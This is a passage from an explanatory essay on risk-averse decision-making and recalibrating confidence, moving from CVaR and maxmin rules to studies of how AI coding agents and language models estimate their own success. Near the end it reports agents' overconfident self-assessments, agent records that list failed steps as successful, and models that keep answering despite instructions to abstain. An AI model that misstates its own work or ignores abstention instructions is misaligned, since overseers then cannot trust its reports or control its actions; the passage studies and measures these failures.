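The agent can also reach −5.0 by raising the chance of failure from 3% to 30% and then taking an ordinary expected value, 0.70 − 0.30 × 19. This works for any action. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, CVaR is the lowest expected value the agent can get by changing the probabilities, if no outcome's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/α:

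$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{q\,\le\,p/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_q[\text{payoff}]$$

Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the tilted ones. When α is 10%, the 3% probability can rise to at most 30%.

CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four conditions listed in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020). One is that the risk of two actions combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. *On the Correspondence and the Risk Contribution* (2022) credits Artzner and colleagues (1999) with showing that every coherent measure is a worst-case expected value over some set of probabilities.

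The operator can make the same decisions without tilting anything, by raising the required confidence. The tilted chance of failure, (1 − c)/α, must be no higher than the tolerable chance of failure, 1/(1 + λ), so

$$\tau=1-\frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda}$$

When λ is 19 and α is 10%, the required confidence is 99.5%. An operator who reports 97% and requires 99.5% acts the same way as one who reports 70% and requires 95%.

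### Why other people can't use the tilted figure

The tilt depends on which outcome is bad for the agent. Suppose a colleague is deciding whether to keep a recovery team on standby during the deletion. Keeping it there loses 1 unit if the deletion works and gains 19 if it fails. The deletion works in all of the colleague's worst 10% of outcomes, so the tilted chance of failure is 0% and the team is worth −1. For the decision about whether to delete, the same evidence and attitude to risk give a tilted chance of failure of 30%.

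If the operator wrote 30% in the change request, a colleague who wanted the best average outcome would value the team at 0.30 × 19 − 0.70 = 5.0 units. At the true probability of 3%, the team is worth −0.40 units.

The operator can't treat 30% as a belief either. Deleting the tables is worth −5.0 alone, and putting the team on standby is worth −1 alone. Doing both yields exactly 0 whatever happens, so the combination is worth 0. If these were expected values based on one probability, the first two would add up to the third, but they add up to −6.

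*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) includes a general theorem that a forecaster must be calibrated if people can do no better than treat its probabilities as true, whatever decision they face. Probabilities skewed toward pessimism will therefore mislead someone who relies on them to make a decision.

Risk aversion also weakens the earlier argument that a proper score rewards honesty, because that argument assumed a forecaster who cares about the average penalty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty may not be the best policy for a forecaster who cares about the worst penalties. In the paper's example, an event has an 80% chance, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster minds only the part of a penalty above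 0.5, the best report is about 61%. Reporting 80% brings a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, with an average of 0.50. Reporting 61% brings penalties of 0.50 and 0.93, with a higher average of 0.59.

This hedge moves the reported probability towards the middle regardless of which outcome would do more harm, so it doesn't support exaggerating dangers. It suggests that anyone who wants honest probabilities should judge forecasters by their average scores rather than their worst misses.

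### When the probability itself is in doubt

An agent using CVaR takes the 97% as given. An agent that doubts the figure can be cautious in a different way. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2019) describes a doctor who thinks each of two patients has a two in three chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The tests all agree for one patient but conflict for the other. A doctor who maximises expected value must recommend the same treatment to both, just as the newcomer and the veteran, who both said 90%, should value a single change equally. Hill argues that more caution with the second patient would be reasonable.

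The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule for such cases, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. The agent keeps a set of plausible probabilities, calculates each action's expected value under the least favourable one, and picks the action with the highest result. For example, a record of 97 successes in 100 changes is compatible with a true success rate of about 92% to 99%. At 92% the deletion is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 19 = −0.60 units, so a maxmin operator does not go ahead with it.

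Simeone gives a practical reason for using such sets. When an agent estimates an action's value from past results, the true value falls short of the estimate about half the time. If the agent instead uses the worst-case value over a set that contains the true probabilities 95% of the time, the true value falls short at most 5% of the time.

This protection can require a lot of data. By a simple formula in the same lecture notes, the margin for 100 past changes is about 15 points, which extends the set down to 82%. The operator would need about 5,500 changes with the same record to raise the lower end to 95%. With sharper methods for yes-or-no outcomes, which give the 92% above, about 500 changes would be enough.

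As with the tilt, the least favourable probability depends on the action. For the colleague with the recovery team it is 99%, because the team is then most likely to be wasted. An operator who reports the whole range, 92% to 99%, lets each reader use the end that is less favourable to their own action.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

Hill proposes that the stakes should determine how wide a set the agent uses. The sets are nested, like a scientific community with its leading scientists at the centre, all professors around them, and every active researcher around those. A minor decision can rely on a claim that all the leading scientists accept, while a major decision needs one that every active researcher accepts.

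Suppose the operator's best guess is 97%, and they are fairly sure the true figure is between 96% and 98% and very sure it is between 94% and 99%. The table shows the maxmin rule applied to the set chosen for each loss.

| Loss from failure | Range used | Value at 97% | Value at the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% only | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 96% to 98% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 94% to 99% | 0.40 | −0.20 |

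The operator holds back only in the last case. An experienced operator whose widest range was 96.5% to 97.5% would go ahead in that case too, because the deletion is worth 0.30 units even at 96.5%.

This counts the stakes twice, first as the loss of 19 and then in the width of the range, so an agent who wants the best average result will do worse by using it. Unlike a flat discount, though, the extra caution shrinks as evidence accumulates, and it doesn't change the report. The operator can give everyone the same three ranges, and each reader can choose the one that suits their stakes.

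Climate scientists already publish figures in roughly this form. The talk *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the IPCC's estimates of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that warming of 2.5°C to 4°C is "likely", but only medium confidence that warming below 5°C is "very likely". A planner with little at stake can use both statements and put the chance of more than 5°C at 10% or less. A planner with enough at stake to need high confidence can use only the first. "Likely" means at least 66%, so for this planner the chance of more than 5°C could be as high as 34%.

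### Being cautious without changing the credence

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), puts the caution somewhere else. Her agent has one credence and a *risk function* r, which sets how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an action with two outcomes,

$$\text{value}=\text{worst}+r(c)\times(\text{best}-\text{worst})$$

If r(c) = c, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(c) = c², the deletion is worth −19 + 0.9409 × 20 = −0.18, so the agent does not delete. Using c² raises the required confidence from 95% to about 97.5%, but the agent still answers 97% if asked how likely the deletion is to work.

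CVaR fits the same formula. For the worst 10% of outcomes, r(c) is zero up to a credence of 90% and then rises linearly to 1, so r(0.97) is 0.70. The agent can therefore treat the 70% from the first calculation as a decision weight rather than as its credence about the deletion.

The operator might refuse to delete the tables because they expect failure or because they dread it. Checking a log of how such changes turned out can help distinguish the two. If 97 of 100 worked, an operator who really believed in a 30% chance of failure would be badly miscalibrated, while Buchak's agent would be perfectly calibrated and just as careful. Buchak's approach is clearly better for an agent that has to state its confidence.

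### Acting on a prediction set

Some agents prefer a guarantee to a good average, such as the highest value they can count on at least 90% of the time. In finance this is called the *value at risk*. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that such an agent doesn't need the probabilities, only a *prediction set*, which is a set of possible outcomes built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The agent then picks the action with the best worst case inside the set.

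Their main experiment used chest X-rays, with the values below for each action and condition. The probabilities are invented here, for one patient.

| Condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 70% | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 12% | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 9% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
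| Average value | | 0.99 | 7.90 | 3.84 | 7.12 |
| Value reached at least 90% of the time | | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Antibiotics have the highest average value, but ordering more tests has the highest guaranteed value. Suppose the doctor knows only that the patient has pneumonia, COVID-19 or a lung opacity, a set with a 91% chance of containing the truth. Within this set, the actions' lowest values are 0, 3, 3 and 7. The doctor chooses more tests, which have the 7, and the guarantee is no worse than it was with the probabilities.

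The proof has two parts. First, the set contains the true condition at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the chosen action does at least as well as its worst case in the set. That worst case is therefore a valid guarantee. Second, the action with the best guarantee in this example is more tests, at 7. The set of all conditions in which this action achieves 7 or more must contain the true condition at least 90% of the time, and applying the worst-case rule to that set gives a guarantee of at least 7.

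However, the set has to suit the payoffs. Healthy, pneumonia and COVID-19 also have a combined probability of 91%, but the highest payoff the doctor can guarantee if one of them is correct is only 4. A doctor with different priorities might need another set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Here the doctor wouldn't learn that pneumonia alone has a 70% chance.

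Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on real X-rays against a policy that picks the action with the best average value according to a calibrated model. That policy chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With prediction sets allowed to miss the true diagnosis 2% of the time, their method reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average value by less than 5%.

The table of values may be what makes this argument for risk aversion look strong. It gives an untreated COVID-19 patient a value of 0 and a healthy person on needless antibiotics a value of 2, as if the two mistakes were almost equally bad. Anyone shocked by the 60% probably thinks missing COVID-19 is much worse than the table implies. If they put a larger loss in the table, the best-average policy would become more careful too.

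A guarantee of this kind can also allow reckless actions. In the database example, the set containing only "the deletion works" has a 97% chance of being right, so an operator who wants a 90% guarantee ignores the possibility of failure and goes ahead, even if failure would lose 19 million units. Simeone notes that value at risk limits how often things go wrong but not how badly, and recommends CVaR when severity matters. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) finds that CVaR leads to a similar prediction set, but the agent then chooses its action by the average loss beyond a threshold rather than the worst case in the set.

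### Fitting an approximation to the losses

In Bayesian statistics, the *posterior* is the set of probabilities an agent should assign after seeing the evidence. Programs often can't compute it exactly because the model is too complex, so they approximate it with a simpler distribution. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) argue that the choice of distribution should depend on the losses.

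Their example is a nuclear plant whose temperature the operator can't measure exactly. To put numbers on it, suppose there is a 95% chance that the temperature is around 300° and a 5% chance that it is around 400°, give or take 10° in both cases. Above 380°, the plant melts down and loses 100 units unless the operator has shut it down. Shutting down always loses 1 unit, so it is right when the chance of being above 380° is more than 1%.

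| Description of the temperature | Chance of more than 380° | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, with two humps | 4.9% | Shut down |
| Bell curve fitted to the larger hump | Almost 0% | Keep running |
| Bell curve with the right average and spread | 0.09% | Keep running |
| Bell curve widened to suit the losses | 1.6% | Shut down |

The widened curve describes the temperature less well than the curve with the right average and spread, but it leads to the right decision. This supports letting losses influence a probability, but only when the exact posterior can't be calculated. As Lacoste-Julien and colleagues stress, the exact posterior doesn't depend on the losses, so an operator who could calculate the 4.9% should report that.

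The widened curve is dangerous for anyone else to rely on. Suppose a nearby hospital should evacuate if the chance of a meltdown is above 3%. The true chance is 4.9%, but a hospital that relied on the 1.6% would stay. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which describes what the agent thinks about uncertain outcomes, from a decision posterior, a rule for acting that the agent chooses after seeing the data. Anyone who uses a probability needs to know which kind of posterior it came from.

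Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the losses separate from the probabilities. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) puts the losses in their own factor, and removing that factor leaves an ordinary approximation of the posterior. In the paper's version of the reactor problem, only the new method shut the reactor down, while two standard methods and an earlier loss-calibrated one left it running. The new method's gains on other simulated problems were modest. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) takes predictions produced by any method and adjusts them for the losses afterwards, so a team can keep the unadjusted predictions for other uses.

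### Can a pessimist still act, and keep to a plan?

Critics of worst-case rules usually object that they lead to paralysis. With a wide enough set of probabilities, almost every action has a terrible worst case, so an agent that values doing nothing at 0 will do nothing. Being equally pessimistic about inaction partly solves this problem. Suppose a security patch for the database has an 80% to 98% chance of working, with the usual gain of 1 if it works and loss of 19 if it fails. Without the patch, there is a 5% to 90% chance of a break-in that would lose 10 units. The worst-case expected values are −3 with the patch and −9 without it, so a maxmin operator installs the patch.

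Hill's proposal uses narrow sets of probabilities to avoid indecision when the stakes are low, but it can leave the agent undecided when they are high. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a person has no settled preference when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Hill suggests ways to choose anyway, such as relying only on beliefs held with enough confidence.

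Inconsistency over time is harder to answer. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Before someone draws a ball, you must name red or black. You win $100 if the ball is yellow or has the colour you named. Naming black wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, while naming red might win with only 30, so the maxmin rule favours black.

You now learn that the ball isn't yellow, and you are allowed to switch from black to red. There might be no black balls, so the worst-case chance is zero for black and one in three for red, and under the rule you switch. If you had paid a small fee to name black and another to change to red, you would have paid twice for a choice you could have had for nothing. CVaR and Buchak's rule can cause similar reversals. An agent that maximises expected value with one credence, and updates it in the usual way,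 never has this problem.

*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) suggests that surprising evidence may be a reason to drop the probabilities that made it seem very unlikely. That would narrow the set in some cases, but not by enough here, because every possible mix gave at least a one in three chance that the ball wouldn't be yellow. A cautious agent can instead decide in advance what it will do after each piece of news and keep to that plan. Before running the rehearsal, the database operator could write into the change procedure which results will allow the deletion.

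## How is an overstated confidence corrected before an action?

If changes rated at 97% work only 90% of the time, any rule the operator writes into the change procedure will approve the wrong changes. The 97% has to be lowered to 90% before anyone compares it with the required 95%. *Recalibration* is the usual way to find the size of this evidence-based discount.

### Fitting a map

The operator first collects past changes similar to the planned one, with the confidence stated before each change and the outcome. The next step is to fit a map, a rule that turns any stated confidence c into a corrected confidence q. The best-known map is *Platt scaling*, named after the computer scientist John Platt. It has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

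$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{b}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{a}$$

The operator chooses the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If a is 1, the map divides all the odds by a fixed number, as the stakes-based discount did with λ, but here the divisor comes from the recorded outcomes rather than the loss.

*Temperature scaling* uses one number, T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that it is Platt scaling without the shift, so b is 0 and a is 1/T. The table shows two maps that both turn 97% into 90%.

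| Stated confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 1.58 | Odds divided by 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 60% | 56% | 29% |
| 80% | 71% | 53% |
| 97% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 98% |

The two maps give very different values for the lower ratings, so the operator needs results from those ratings too. For a yes-or-no confidence, temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and can't move a higher confidence below it, so it can't correct an agent that predicts 77% and succeeds 22% of the time.

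*Isotonic regression* requires only that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one, and assumes no formula relating the two. Suppose 15 of 20 changes rated at 80% worked, but only 14 of 20 rated at 90% did. The higher-rated group succeeded less often, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and corrects both ratings to 29/40, or 72.5%.

A more flexible correction needs more data to fit. Guo and colleagues tried several corrections on a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. An extended form of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 parameters fitted to 5,000 photographs, raised the error to 25.5%. On a set of news articles where the network was already well calibrated, five of the six corrections made its calibration slightly worse.

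The operator should therefore test the map on changes that were not used to fit it. If the log is short, the operator can split it into five parts, fit the map on four, use it to correct the confidences in the fifth, and repeat until every change has a corrected confidence from a map fitted without it. The most important result is the success rate among changes with a corrected confidence of 95% or more, since those are the ones that will go ahead.

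The operator compares the confidence with τ only after correcting it. The deletion looked worthwhile at the stated 97%, but at the corrected 90% it would lose 1 unit on average, so the operator does not delete the tables.

### Better calibrated, but no better at telling cases apart

Platt scaling with a positive slope *a* keeps the cases in the same order, as a uniform discount does, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, but it can create ties, as it did between 80% and 90%.

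*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested ways of estimating whether small coding agents had succeeded. One method averaged the probabilities a model had given to its own words, then fitted a curve to convert that average into a probability of success. For one model on Python tasks, the resulting estimates had an almost perfect expected calibration error of 0.002, but their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures. Their Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 that would result from stating the model's overall success rate of 35.6% every time.

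The operator has a milder form of this problem. Of 100 changes rated at 97%, 90 would work and 10 would fail, so the correction lowers all of them to 90%. The operator then makes none of them. This avoids the loss of 100 units from making them all, but it also rules out the 90 that would work, because no map can separate them from the 10 that would fail.

If the rehearsal described earlier goes smoothly, that new evidence raises the corrected confidence from 90% to about 95.5%, just enough to go ahead. Over the 100 changes, an operator who acts only after a smooth rehearsal gains about 9.5 units, before deducting anything for the rehearsals.

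### How many past cases does it take?

High stakes make a correction hard to verify, because the required confidence is then close to 100% and failures are rare. Suppose the operator has made n similar changes without a failure. If the true success rate were R, the chance of such a run would be Rⁿ. To be 95% sure that the success rate is at least R, the operator needs a run long enough that this chance is 5% or less:

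$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

Engineers call this a *success run*. Quality Digest gives the standard example of 59 trials for a rate of 95%. The last column below shows how many trials the operator needs if one fails.

| Required confidence | Penalty ratio λ | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

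An operator who makes one such change every working day would need about 12 years to reach 2,995 trials. The trials must also be independent and similar to the planned change, so running one script 59 times on the same test copy is closer to one trial than to 59.

Even a good operator will usually fail a test that requires 59 successes in a row. If the operator's true success rate is 97%, which is high enough to act on when 95% is required, the chance of passing is only about 17%.

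A fitted map can hide how little data there is at the top of the scale. If all 12 changes rated at 99% have worked, isotonic regression corrects 99% to 100%, and no penalty for failure, however large, would stop the operator from acting. But a true success rate of 78% would produce 12 successes in a row about one time in twenty. Platt scaling avoids 100% by extending its curve into the region with few results, so the corrected value there depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

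Reducing the loss is often easier for the operator than collecting the evidence. If a backup reduces the loss from 999 units to 19, the required confidence falls from 99.9% to 95%, and the operator needs 59 trials without a failure instead of 2,995.

### Using a lower bound

When the record is short, the operator can state a *one-sided lower bound*, the lowest success rate that the record doesn't rule out at a chosen level of assurance. With 95% assurance, the bound is about 78% after 12 successes without a failure and 95% after 59. The 92% given earlier for 97 successes in 100 was also a lower bound.

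Using a lower bound on the success rate is easier to defend than taking a few points off the stated confidence to be safe. The bound is calculated from the record, anyone can check the calculation, and it rises towards the observed success rate as more results come in. A lower bound suits an approver who wants to be fairly sure that a type of change is reliable enough before allowing it at all.

The lower bound differs from the probability that the next change will work. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run*, a 1997 review, also covers a Bayesian version that initially treats every success rate as equally plausible. On that assumption, the operator needs 58 successes instead of 59 for the same assurance, and after 59 successes the probability that the next change works is 60/61, or about 98.4%. A colleague planning backups should therefore expect between one and two failures per hundred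 changes, but would prepare for five if the operator wrote only "95%". The operator can avoid this by writing "about 98%; lower bound 95%, from 59 trials without a failure".

The assurance level should also stay the same when the stakes rise. With the same 59 successes, demanding 99% assurance because a failure would be serious lowers the bound to about 92.5%. This counts the stakes twice, as using a wider range does.

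### The outcomes nobody sees

The log contains outcomes only for changes the operator made. If the operator makes only changes rated at 95% or above, they will soon learn from the log whether changes rated at 97% fail too often. They won't learn that changes rated at 80% would have worked 96% of the time, because nobody made those changes. Underconfidence lower on the scale can therefore last indefinitely, even as overconfidence at the top gets corrected.

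The correction can stop updating for the same reason. Once the operator lowers 97% to 90% and stops making those changes, the log gains no new results. If the operator's judgment later improves, the operator will still lower 97% to 90% based on the old results.

Other people's decisions can also distort the record. Suppose a colleague reviews 100 changes rated at 97% confidence and blocks ten, five of which would have failed. Of the 90 that go ahead, 88 work, so the log shows a success rate of almost 98%. If the team concludes from this that it no longer needs the colleague, the success rate falls to 93%. If each success gains 1 unit and each failure loses 19, the result for every 100 proposed changes goes from a gain of 50 units to a loss of 40.

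The team can get some of the missing results by trying rejected changes on test copies, or by allowing a random sample of the ones it can easily undo. Neither method works well for irreversible changes to a live database, where the operator most needs the results.

### What coding agents predict about their own work

Software benchmarks avoid this problem because the agent attempts every task and tests show whether it succeeded. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues used one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to study how well AI agents predict their own success. Its tasks are changes to real software that average 107 lines across four files. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks.

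A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but couldn't run the tests. The researchers asked for estimates before the work started, when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and after the agent had seen the finished patch. In another version, they told the agent to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
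|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

These errors would matter even at modest stakes. If a faulty patch loses as much as a good one gains, a team that believed Gemini's 77% estimate would expect to gain 0.54 units per patch but would lose 0.56.

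The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. All three models' estimates were slightly better at this before the work than after it, although the models had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The differences between the estimates before and after the work could easily be due to chance, however. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

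Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the added doubt did little to show which tasks would fail.

Agreement between models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right.

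### Lowering every estimate, or only the wrong ones

Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The agents may have found real faults, or they may have just lowered their estimates for every patch, good or bad. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate also brings the estimates closer to the truth overall.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug hunt finds real problems by comparing how far the confidence estimates fell on good and faulty patches. If it does, the estimates should fall further on the faulty ones.

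| Average fall in the estimate | Good patches | Faulty patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and faulty patches. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates worked far better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt, and it needed no second review. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have lowered estimates more for faulty patches than for good ones, and their AUROC rose. In one case, a reviewer looking for faults noticed that a patch fetched a new field but never displayed it, and gave 25% where the ordinary reviewer had given 85%. But with so few successful patches, the difference between good and faulty patches was not statistically significant for either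 model.

The 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT's estimates hardly separated good patches from bad, so a fitted map would give nearly every patch something close to 35%. On another 100 tasks, the success rate could easily differ from that by five points by chance. Still, a corrected estimate of about 35% is low enough to justify not accepting any of these patches without a better check.

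The researchers also tried taking the lower of the two estimates made before and after the work. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but hardly changed Gemini's. They conclude that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually right.

That conclusion should be treated with caution, because almost any lower number would have been closer to success rates of 22% to 35%. The higher of the two estimates separated good patches from bad ones better than the lower one did, with an AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.57 for GPT and 0.65 versus 0.54 for Claude. The intervals are too wide to show whether this difference is real, but if it is, a team that recalibrates would do better to start from the higher estimate and lower it with the recalibration map.

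### When the correction goes out of date

A correction fitted to one agent may be badly wrong for its successor. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had passed 80.8% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which gives agents coding tasks in interactive sessions. GPT-5.2-Codex was tested in a different format, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if an agent with that success rate accurately predicted an 81% chance of success, subtracting the 38 points that GPT-5.2-Codex needed would lower its estimate to 43%.

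Newer models also err in different directions. In early experiments for *AgentTime*, a study of how agents manage time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs and then predict their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, predicting scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually *underrated* itself, typically by more than 10 points. These are predicted scores, not probabilities of success, but subtracting 20 points from every model's predictions would have made Opus 5's less accurate.

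Two agents can state the same confidence about the same task and have very different success rates. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. On one task, the large open model GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both estimated 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

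The map may also need refitting when the tasks change. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the two small models by 22 and 38. On the harder one, all three models predicted lower success rates, but their actual success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. A discount fitted on the easier tasks would have been slightly too small for the harder ones.

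### Reading the chance of success from inside the model

Recalibration can't improve discrimination, so some researchers look for a better signal than the confidence an agent states. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, as it works. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict success or failure from these representations.

Mammen and colleagues built such a probe in September 2026 for three small open models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. It averages the model's internal state at the end of each action, compresses the result to 64 numbers and estimates the chance of success. A Platt map then corrects the estimate. Its slope, a, is restricted to zero or more so that the map never reverses the order of the cases. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. In all nine combinations of model and task type, either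 this probe or a second one that tracks how the internal state changes had a better AUROC and Brier score than methods using only the model's output probabilities.

Other studies predict success or failure earlier. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted failure in a text-based crafting game after a single round, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success before the model writes anything, though simple probes became less accurate when the model reasoned at length.

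But these probes may mostly be recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

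They then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same model. Early in an attempt, probes on two open models had an average AUROC of only 0.51. Prediction improved later in an attempt and was harder for stronger models. In their simulations, stopping doubtful attempts early became worthwhile only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Mammen and colleagues ran each model once per task, so we can't tell from their figures how much of their result comes from task difficulty.

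Training an agent to state better confidences seems to have a similar limit. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a small model on household tasks in a text-based game, using the Brier score to reward confidences close to the final outcome. The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that it usually fails, since its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. It also got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail, although there was some early improvement at this in a second game.

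Knowing how hard a task is helps an operator decide whether to attempt it. For example, if deletions on an unfamiliar type of database are hard, that justifies a lower confidence. Task difficulty doesn't help an operator who has already chosen the task and wants to know whether today's script contains a mistake.

Probes seem more promising for checking whether an earlier step worked. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested cases where an agent's record listed a step as successful, whether or not it was. Probes distinguished actual successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than that of the model's own score. An operator about to delete tables might use such a probe to check a record that marks the backup as complete, but restoring a few tables from the backup would be a much better test.

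## Do language models hold back when errors cost more, and can they be trained to?

Correcting an agent's confidence helps only if the agent acts on it. An operator who needs to be 95% confident before deleting the tables, but reports 90% and deletes them anyway, gains nothing from being calibrated. Researchers have tested whether language models act on their confidence, usually by giving points for right answers, deducting points for wrong ones and giving zero for abstaining.

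### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test called RiskEval on ten models from 2025. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. The prompt included these scores but not the required confidence, which rises from 9% to 99% as λ increases over that range. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

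As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence changed little, as it should, but they also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini (August 2025) stated an average confidence of 67%. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, the expected score for an answer is 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points. GPT-5-mini's choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. Telling the models to abstain when their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

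Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had made the decision by comparing the model's stated confidence with λ/(1 + λ). They divided the scores by 1 + λ so that they could be compared across penalties. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score with the required confidence applied |
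|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The program improved all ten models' scores, but every score was still below 0, the score for always abstaining. This was because the stated confidences were much too high, so too many wrong answers still met the required confidence. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, mainly because it stated such low confidences that the program rejected nearly all its answers.

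GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated on GPQA Diamond, with an expected calibration error of 0.09 instead of 0.58. The program raised the model's score there from −0.181 to +0.007, slightly better than always abstaining. Underconfidence also lowered scores slightly on the school mathematics questions, where GPT-5-nano stated 81% confidence on average although it was nearly always right, so the program rejected correct answers.

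### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

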